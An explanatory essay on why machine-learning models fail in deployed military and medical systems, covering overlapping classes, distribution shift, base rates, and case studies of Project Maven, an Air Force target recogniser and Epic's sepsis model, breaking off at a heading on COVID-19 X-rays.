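# Statistical Limits of Machine Learning and Failures in Deployed Mission Systems

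## How a model learns from data, and what counts as an intrinsic failure

In machine learning, a computer infers a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The inferred rule, called a model, takes an input such as a photograph, a radar trace or a sentence and returns a category, a number or more text. Hospitals, carmakers and armed forces use these models in mission systems, which are deployed systems whose outputs are used in consequential operations such as targeting, intelligence analysis, driving or clinical care. The nearest established term is "safety-critical system", which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies to systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. "Mission system" is slightly broader because it includes intelligence analysis, where a wrong estimate may cause harm only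 after several people have acted on it.

An intrinsic failure is a wrong output that arises from how developers fitted a model to data, with no adversary involved. These failures happen because a model is an estimate from a sample, and estimates are sometimes wrong. In an attack, someone tries to make the model fail by choosing its inputs or by tampering with its data or software.

### Fitting a classifier

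The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose an army wants a camera system that tells two types of vehicle apart. Its developers collect *n* examples, each a pair: an input *x* (the image, or measurements taken from it) and the correct label *y*. They choose a family of candidate functions *f*, which might be simple cut-off rules or neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They also choose a loss function ℓ, which puts a price on each mistake; the plainest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the average charge over the examples is small:

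training loss = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

The army already knows the labels of those *n* vehicles. It cares about the ones the camera has yet to see, and for them the relevant quantity is the average charge over the whole population of cases, with each case weighted by how often it occurs:

expected loss = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the whole population. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that one can write down a formula for the best possible classifier (pick the more probable label for each input) but cannot use it, since the probabilities are unknown.

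A low training loss is weak evidence of a low expected loss. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a physicist who measures the force needed to drag objects of different weights across a rough surface. A wriggling curve can pass through every measurement, giving a training loss of zero, while a straight line misses most of them slightly. The physicist will still prefer the line and attribute the misses to measurement error. If the line is right, the curve will predict the force for the next object badly. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples from training as a test set and measure the loss on them.

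Test sets and the mathematical theory both rely on the assumption that the training cases and all future cases are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. The population that supplied the training data is called the training distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think independence is a safe assumption for handwritten digits collected from many different writers, but plainly false in drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists hand-pick the few compounds they label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states in a footnote that independence typically fails in practice. The assumption that the distribution stays fixed fails whenever a hospital buys a different scanner or an army moves to a different climate. Theorists have proved bounds on the loss on new inputs, but the National Academies note that these bounds depend on assumptions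 that do not hold in practice.

### What a language model learns

A language model fits the same scheme. Its examples are passages of text, and the labels come free: at each position the input is everything written so far and the label is the next word. The model returns a probability for every possible next word, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that in fact followed. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69; a word to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.6. Added up over a passage *x*, these charges come to −log *q*(*x*), where *q*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. The expected loss is then

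E[−log *q*(*X*)]

with the average running over the distribution *p* of text that people actually write. This is the cross-entropy, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, produces a base model that estimates how people write. Developers then train this model further on desired behaviour. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) stress that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, not from the word-by-word procedure. A base model that matched the distribution exactly would make no errors if its training text contained none, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

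The loss contains no term for truth. A true sentence gets a higher probability than a false one only to the extent that people write it more often or the model has learned a pattern that separates the two. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word training therefore creates a statistical pressure towards hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements.

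### Three sources of error when nothing has changed

Grant the same-distribution assumption in full, so that the model meets in use exactly the mix of cases it met in training. It will still err. The decomposition in von Luxburg and Schölkopf amounts to this:

expected loss = loss of the best possible classifier + loss from the model family + loss from the limited sample

**Overlapping classes.** Even the best possible classifier makes errors when the same input can have different labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 m tall are men, any guess about a person of that height will be wrong at least 40% of the time, however much training data is available.

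Suppose the measured lengths of the two vehicle types follow normal distributions (bell curves), with a mean of 6 m for type A and 7 m for type B. Both have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.5 m, so the means are two standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the camera records equal numbers of each type and reports only length. The best classifier picks the type whose curve is higher at the measured length. Because the curves have the same shape and the types are equally common, that is the type with the nearer mean, so the classifier labels vehicles shorter than 6.5 m as type A and longer ones as type B.

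The cut at 6.5 m lies one standard deviation above the mean of type A. In a normal distribution, 15.9% of the mass lies beyond that point, so the classifier mistakes 15.9% of type A vehicles for type B. By symmetry, it mistakes the same share of type B vehicles for type A. The overall error rate is therefore about 16%, and no classifier that uses length alone can do better, however large its neural network or training set. Errors are concentrated near the cut. For example, a vehicle that measures 6.25 m has a 73% probability of being type A, so classifying vehicles of that length as type A is the best choice but is wrong 27% of the time.

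The minimum error depends on the measurements as well as the vehicles. If the system also measured width, and width separated the types equally well and varied independently of length within each type, the minimum would fall from 16% to about 8%. A sharper sensor that halved the spread in measured length would instead reduce it to about 2%. The 16% figure is also for equal numbers of the two types. If one type is much rarer, the best classifier has a lower overall error rate, but most of its errors are on the rare type.

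**Too few examples** can raise the error rate. The army's developers do not know that the right cut is 6.5 m, so they have to estimate it from the vehicles they have measured. If a small and slightly unlucky sample leads them to put it at 6.75 m, the error rate rises from 16% to about 19%. With more vehicles, the estimate would settle towards 6.5 m and the extra three points of error would shrink towards zero.

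That outcome depends on the learner using the extra data well. In another of von Luxburg and Schölkopf's examples, 90% of cases are labelled "plus" regardless of the input, so the best rule always answers "plus" and is wrong 10% of the time. A rule that copies the label of the single most similar training example is wrong about 18% of the time, whether it has a thousand examples or a million, because each answer still depends on one noisy label. A vote among the hundred most similar examples brings the error rate very close to 10%. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such a vote approaches the lowest possible error rate for every distribution as the sample grows, provided that the number of examples voting also grows, but more slowly than the sample. His theorem describes the limit of infinite data, and mission systems have only finite data.

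Data can also be too scarce in only part of the input range. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, show a curve fitted to eleven noisy points from a parabola. The curve follows the parabola closely where the points are dense but departs from it in a wide gap between two points. The model still returns a value inside the gap, and nothing in the value itself shows that it is less reliable.

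**A model family that cannot represent the pattern.** Suppose type A comes in a short variant and a long one, in equal numbers, with type B between them in length. A rule with a single cut-off must misclassify one of the variants, which is about a quarter of all vehicles. More data will locate the best cut-off more precisely but won't remove this error. A rule with two cut-offs removes it.

Kalai and colleagues give a linguistic version. Trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it has to treat the two sentences alike. If they are equally common, it errs at least half the time.

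Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a trade-off in choosing the size of the family of functions. A larger family is more likely to contain a good function, but it also gives the training algorithm more ways to fit chance features of a particular sample, so the loss from limited data grows.

### Two senses of "intrinsic"

An error can be intrinsic to machine learning in a strong or a weak sense. It is intrinsic in the strong sense if no learner could have avoided it. It is intrinsic in the weak sense if the usual way of training keeps producing it, though better data, a better model or different training could reduce it. Of the errors above, only those from overlapping classes are intrinsic in the strong sense. The trigram model's muddled pronouns and the three extra points from the misplaced cut are intrinsic in the weak sense.

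Even the strong sense of intrinsic failure is conditional. It describes an error rate, not individual errors. For example, a classifier with its cut at 6.8 m would get a 6.7 m type A vehicle right but would make more mistakes elsewhere. The strong sense also applies only to the given inputs, as the width measurement showed. Finally, it assumes that the system must always answer. Allowing the vehicle classifier to abstain reduces its wrong answers, even though the overlap remains. If it passes a case to a person whenever the length falls within 25 cm of the cut, it abstains on about 24% of vehicles, and its wrong answers drop from 16% of all vehicles to about 7%.

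Writers on deployed AI do not always distinguish between the two senses of intrinsic failure. Stadelmann and colleagues, who write for military readers without a technical background, say of AI results that "being error-free is not part of the methodology", and that existing mitigations treat symptoms of the statistical method. This is a sound warning about any single output, but it does not establish that any particular kind of error is permanent. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else. Their own proof that errors are unavoidable applies only to base models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the training text in a certain minimal way. The proof ties these errors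 to the standard training objective, which is strong support for calling them intrinsic in the weak sense, but it does not rule out other designs that avoid them.

Research on hallucination uses "intrinsic" in a third, unrelated sense. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic when the output contradicts the source text, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the original article gives 2019. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses the term for output inconsistent with the input context. Kalai and colleagues use it for contradictions of the user's prompt. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. In the hallucination literature that is an intrinsic error, because the prompt contains the answer. It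 is also an intrinsic failure, but only in the weak sense, because DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that such models receive text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as single letters.

### Learned models and written rules

Conventional software also fails, but an investigator can trace the fault to specific code. If a programmer writes "report type B above 6.5 m" where the requirement was 6.0 m, the investigator can find the line, compare it with the requirement and correct it. Established safety practice relies on this. The National Academies list the usual tools, including code analysis, model checking (an exhaustive search of a program's possible states) and tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. They warn that these tools may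 not be enough for learned components.

A learned cut-off of 6.5 m would be just as easy to read, but it comes from a sample, not a requirement, so an investigator who finds it needs more data to tell whether it is wrong. A deep neural network has no such readable cut-off, because training sets millions or billions of parameters together, and engineers cannot inspect them for gaps as they would inspect code.

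Developers turn to machine learning mostly where nobody can write the rule down. Stadelmann and colleagues recall CYC, an attempt to encode common knowledge as logical facts and rules, which took about 100 person-years of work and still did not connect messy measurements to clean logic. Without a written rule, the examples have to serve as the specification. The National Academies call that specification always incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

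The same committee contrasts machine learning with traditional engineering. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards for critical subsystems require failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two figures measure somewhat different things, because one counts misread images and the other counts failures of a whole subsystem. A well-designed system can survive a misread image if another part catches the mistake.

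## When operating conditions differ from the training data

The error rates calculated so far assume that the camera encounters the same mix of vehicles, weather and terrain in use as in its training data. In military and hospital settings, conditions seldom match this closely. Statisticians call a mismatch between the training distribution and the cases encountered in use a distribution shift, and they classify shifts by which part of the distribution has changed.

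### Three kinds of shift

In this section, *p*(*x*) is how often each input occurs, *p*(*y*) is how common each class is, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each class given the input, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while *p*(*y*|*x*) stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a case closer to mission systems, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. The correct label for a truck is the same at night, but the training data included few dark images.

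Error can rise under a covariate shift because data is scarce or because the new inputs are harder for any classifier. Suppose the army moves its vehicle camera to a region where vehicle lengths are spread evenly between 6.25 and 6.75 m, and the odds of type A against type B at each length stay the same. The cut at 6.5 m is still the best one, but the error rate rises from 16% to 38%, and retraining on length would not lower it.

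**The class frequencies change.** In label shift, also called prior probability shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x*|*y*) stays fixed. For example, developers might train a detector on equal numbers of missile launchers and ordinary lorries. On patrol, the launchers look the same as they did in training, but only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher.

Label shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift, because a change in the mix of classes also changes the mix of inputs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference subtle: label shift changes *p*(*y*|*x*), which covariate shift leaves fixed. When the two vehicle types are equally common, a vehicle 6.5 m long has a 50% chance of being type B. If type B falls to one vehicle in ten, that chance falls to 10%. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input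 causes the label. Here the label causes the input, because a vehicle's type determines its length, so a new mix of vehicles is a label shift.

In a **concept shift**, the correct label for the same input changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of sorting news into local and world stories, where the correct label depends on the newspaper's location. A military classifier that labels vehicles as hostile or friendly would face a concept shift if an ally bought the same model of vehicle the enemy uses. A hospital creates one when it adopts a new definition of a disease. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learner, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and label.

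Papers use these terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* also gives the arrival of a class that was absent from training, such as a new type of vehicle, as an example of label shift. That case needs a different remedy, because neither output of a two-way classifier would be correct. Deployed systems usually face several kinds of shift at once.

### A bound on the error in use

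How much can a shift cost? The standard theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a two-way classifier *h* from a family of candidate classifiers, they proved that

error in use ≤ training-domain error + ½ *d* + λ

Training-domain error is the expected share of wrong answers on the training distribution, which a good test set estimates.

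The divergence *d* measures how much the training and field input distributions differ, counting only differences that change how often two classifiers in the family disagree. Each pair of classifiers has a disagreement rate on training inputs and one on field inputs, and *d* is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs.

λ is the smallest sum of training-domain error and error in use that any single classifier in the family can achieve. A small λ means that one classifier could do well in both settings, even if the developers have not found it.

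The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h*\*. When *h* errs in the field, either *h*\* also errs or the two disagree, so the field error of *h* is at most the field error of *h*\* plus the rate at which they disagree in the field. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at most half of *d*. They disagree on training inputs only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training-domain errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

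Developers can estimate *d* without labels from the field. They pool unlabelled images from both places and train a second classifier to tell which place each image came from. If it misassigns 10% of the images from each place, the estimate of *d* is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, which adds half that amount, or 80 percentage points, to the bound. If it does no better than guessing, the estimate is close to zero. The bound holds only if the second classifier comes from a family in which each member marks the images where two of the original classifiers disagree.

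An estimate from finite samples also needs a margin for chance. With *m* unlabelled images from each place, Ben-David and colleagues add

4 × √[(2*V* log 2*m* + log(2/δ)) / *m*]

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails and *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's size (the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way). A single cut-off has *V* = 1. With 10,000 images from each place and δ = 5%, the margin is already 19 points. For a family with a VC dimension of a million, the margin stays above 100 points until *m* reaches roughly 700 million.

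The vehicle example shows how loose the bound can be even without that margin. When all field vehicles measure between 6.25 and 6.75 m, classifiers with cuts at those two lengths disagree on every field vehicle but on only 24% of training vehicles, so half of *d* is 76 points. The best joint classifier cuts at 6.5 m, so λ is 16 + 38 = 54 points. Adding the training-domain error of 16% gives a bound of 146%, while the true error is 38%. The bound is useless as a numerical estimate here, and it usually will be for large neural networks. It is still useful for identifying which quantities must be small before anyone can expect a test result to carry over.

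Developers cannot measure λ without labels from the field. For example, a camera could record exactly the same images in two theatres of war as in training, so that *d* is zero in both. If the labels are unchanged in the first theatre, the classifier errs on 16% of vehicles there. If the two sides have exchanged vehicles in the second, every label is reversed and the classifier errs on 84%. In the second theatre λ equals 1, because any classifier's error rates in training and in use add up to 1. The training error, the images and the divergence are the same in both theatres, so developers can tell them apart only by finding out what some of the vehicles really are.

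Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling to differ little in practice. This is reasonable for their example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is. A team deploying a classifier on a battlefield has to check this assumption, but once it has enough field labels to estimate λ, it can measure the classifier's field error directly and no longer needs the bound. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) refines the formula to allow for noisy labels and hidden causes by letting the label vary at random for a given input, but measuring how labels have changed still requires labels from both the training setting and the field.

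### What an alarm means when targets are rare

A label shift can ruin a detector's usefulness without changing the detector's behaviour on any object. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 95% of targets) and 95% specificity (it stays silent for 95% of everything else). If targets make up a share *p* of the objects, the share of alarms that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, is

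0.95*p* / [0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)]

For 10,000 objects this works out as follows.

| Share of objects that are targets | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

The detector's overall accuracy is 95% in every row. A developer who tests on a balanced set can correctly report that figure, and an operator can still find that five in six alarms are false at a prevalence of 1%, even though the detector isn't faulty. For 95% of alarms to be correct at that prevalence, with the same sensitivity, the developers would have to raise specificity to about 99.95%. The absence of an alarm becomes more reliable as targets become rarer. At 1% prevalence, only 5 of the 9,410 objects that don't trigger an alarm are targets.

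Label shift is also the easiest of the three kinds to correct, because operators can estimate the prevalence from the alarm rate without field labels. In the 1% case, the detector raises 590 alarms per 10,000 objects, a rate of 5.9%. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between sensitivity and false-alarm rate gives (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 1%. But the method relies on *p*(*x*|*y*) staying fixed. If snow raised the false-alarm rate to 6% and nobody noticed, the same calculation would give a prevalence of 2.1%, more than twice the true value.

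Developers who know the prevalence can move the cut-off. If type B falls to one vehicle in ten, the best cut-off for the vehicle classifier moves from 6.5 m to about 7.05 m, and its overall error drops from 16% to 7%, but it then misses 54% of type B vehicles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed target is than a false alarm, which the army has to decide because it can't be calculated from the data.

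### The Air Force target recogniser

The best-known military example of shift is also one of the least detailed. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program at first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson put its accuracy on that data at "maybe about 25 percent".

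The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, though people sometimes describe it as the success rate its makers expected. This overconfidence is a separate problem from the drop in accuracy. Military Times has since described the 25% as a result from "real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test with a second sensor.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That fits a covariate shift, since the viewing angle changes how a missile looks but not its correct label. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change lowered accuracy. Defense One does not report the sample size, the accuracy under the original conditions or how accuracy was defined. The case is good evidence that accuracy can collapse in this way, but it gives little basis for predicting the size of the drop elsewhere.

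The article also explains why armed forces are prone to this problem. Makers of self-driving cars can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians from every side. But armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and almost none from other viewpoints, and they cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers therefore turn to synthetic training data, artificial images generated from real ones.

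### Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video using computer vision. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines these detections with other intelligence to select targets. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Two early accuracy figures for Project Maven seem to conflict but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a claim of about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings, one week into trials in the Middle East. Lawfare reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. A system can label 80% of the real objects correctly and still produce mostly false detections, because a desert has far more rocks that can be mistaken for lorries than it has lorries.

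The comparison with people comes from tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has since written a book on the project, told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it lacked a baseline for human performance. The 84% is therefore best read as one unit's test result. The comparison also leaves out scale and speed. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts a planned drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven detected him in under a second on the same footage.

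The algorithms' performance varied with terrain. The review gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, Manson said, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. These changes in terrain and weather are covariate shifts. The algorithms had a different difficulty with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. They could not tell a destroyed tank from a working one, which is necessary for assessing battle damage.

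Few later figures are available. According to the review, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. If a search area of 100 square kilometres held 50 military vehicles and Maven found every one, about 95% of its detections would still be false. Manson says the public debate lacked concrete information on how the algorithms performed in war, and neither the interview nor the review explains how Maven's testers defined accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, but this finding does not provide a new accuracy figure.

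### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has much better measurements. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

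*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Such models are usually evaluated by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the alerts had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

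That 12% is low partly because few of the patients had sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 66% of alerts would be correct if half the patients had it. Low prevalence does not explain the missed cases, since a sensitivity of 33% means that the model failed to flag two in three septic patients.

The fall in AUC from Epic's figures to Michigan's came partly from a difference in how the two groups defined sepsis. One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two groups evaluated the model against different labels, which is a concept shift between developer and user. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already.

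Hospitals also differ from one another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the original sepsis model found AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that read only the most favourable of those studies could not have known where in that range the model's performance on its own patients would fall.

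### Do broader training and retraining close the gap?

One could reasonably attribute these failures to training data that is too narrow or out of date. If that is right, developers should train on far more varied data, adapt the model to each site and retrain it when conditions change.

There is solid evidence that models perform worse when operating conditions differ from the training data, though much of it is several years old. In 2019, Recht and colleagues created ImageNetV2 by collecting new test images for ImageNet by the original method, and existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The WILDS benchmark, published in 2021, contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals. Models trained with the methods of the time performed much worse on the shifted data. But the same year, OpenAI released CLIP, a model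 trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It matched a conventional network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet and scored 60% on sketches of the same kinds of object, where the conventional network scored 25%.

Broad pretraining makes fewer inputs unfamiliar to a model, so it mainly addresses covariate shift. A model cannot learn from it how often launchers appear on a particular road or how a particular hospital defines sepsis. It also helps only with the kinds of data in the pretraining collection, and near-vertical images of foreign missiles are scarce everywhere. Neither Maven's record nor the sepsis model's isolates the effect of broad pretraining, so the field evidence from 2026 is mostly about adaptation and retraining.

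Adaptation usually means combining a large stock of old labelled data with a little new data. Ben-David and colleagues analysed the simplest scheme, which minimises

α × (error on new data) + (1 − α) × (error on old data)

for some α between 0 and 1. They proved that this weighted error differs from the error in use by at most (1 − α)(½ *d* + λ). Raising α shrinks the damage from the shift, but it makes the model depend more heavily on a small sample, with the chance errors that small samples bring. On a task of judging whether text is positive or negative, intermediate settings of α beat training on either source alone and also beat weighting every example equally.

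The second version of Epic's model is the most informative recent test. Epic released it in 2022 as a different type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic also trained it on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, which removes much of the earlier dispute over labels. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The old model kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

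The new model did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. With the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. This improvement counts against any claim that poor performance under shift is permanent.

The differences between hospitals did not go away.

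| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model separated patients best at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, yet a flag was less reliable there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. At Oregon's prevalence, about half of MetroHealth's flags would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on sepsis that begins outside hospital than on sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more complex and makes up a larger share of cases at specialist centres.

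It is unknown how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of the label at the same time, and all four sites used tuned versions, leaving no untuned version for comparison. The AUC figures also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded these patients on Epic's advice, and they made up 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site.

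The same study also shows how retraining risks fitting the next model partly to the effects of the last one. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as possibly infected once a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to place those orders, and the patient can then be recorded as a case the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with historical ones after the switch, so this effect was probably small at these hospitals. Many health care organisations have also not adopted the newer version. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 used it and more than 100 still used the original.

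Maven's experience in Ukraine also supports retraining, though it took time and considerable labour. The Pentagon collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had its suppliers retrain their algorithms. Manson told The Wire China that scores of 10% to 30% then "started to come back up", but she gave no final figure. According to the review of her book, a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images, and in 2021–22 the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

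In 2023 the programme began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that even with more data, accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

The defence contractor Striveworks (2026) claims to have solved much of this problem. After a Navy demonstration, it announced that its software retrains models within hours and keeps them accurate as conditions at sea change. The announcement contains no accuracy figures, so readers cannot use it to check the claim. Even if the computing takes only hours, someone still has to identify what the new images show, which is quick for a clear view of a destroyer but may take days for a damaged tank under snow. Until then,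 the army is using a model trained for the previous location, and Manson points out that it most wants speed in the opening days of a war.

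## Reliance on the wrong cues, and failure on rare cases

A classifier can fail in a new place, even when the images are just as clear, because it learned in training to recognise something other than the object. Training penalises a model for wrong answers but not for reaching right answers in the wrong way, so any cue that predicts the label in the training data lowers the loss. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it works on the training data but not in general.

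### A model that reads the background

Suppose the army's developers photograph type A vehicles mostly at a forest base and type B vehicles mostly at a desert base, so that the background matches the type in 98% of images. A test set drawn at random from these images will have the same proportion of matches, so a model that ignores the vehicles and uses only the trees or sand will score 98%. If the two types then swap bases, the background will indicate the correct type in 2% of images, and the model will score 2%.

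The earlier classifier, which uses only length, scores 84% before and after the swap. A developer who picks the model with the better test score will pick the one whose accuracy collapses after the swap.

Combining the two cues barely helps. If background and length vary independently within each type, the best rule for the training distribution follows the background unless the length strongly contradicts it. For example, it classifies a vehicle in the forest as type A unless the vehicle is longer than about 7.47 m. This rule misclassifies 1.8% of test images instead of 2%, and 81% of images after the swap. A perfect learner would find the same rule, so the training algorithm is not at fault.

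Now suppose the images also show the turret, and its shape always identifies the type. The best rule then uses the turret and scores 100%, but training may not find it. Learning the background alone cuts the logarithmic loss per image from 0.69, the value for an even guess, to 0.10. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 2% of images where the background misleads, and a large network can memorise those images without learning to use the turret.

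### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images that followed this pattern but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the training images: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule people would choose. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used position in this way.

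Many shortcuts come from ordinary regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, and networks that recognise them there have failed to recognise them on a beach. Networks can also label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, until the researchers realised that the rats were smelling the paint.

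Geirhos and colleagues argue that models still learn shortcuts when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because the larger sample contains the same regularities. Tests of much larger models support this argument. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. They then asked leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the stripes or legs. The models averaged 17% correct and mostly gave the usual number. They did better when the researchers removed the background.

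### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

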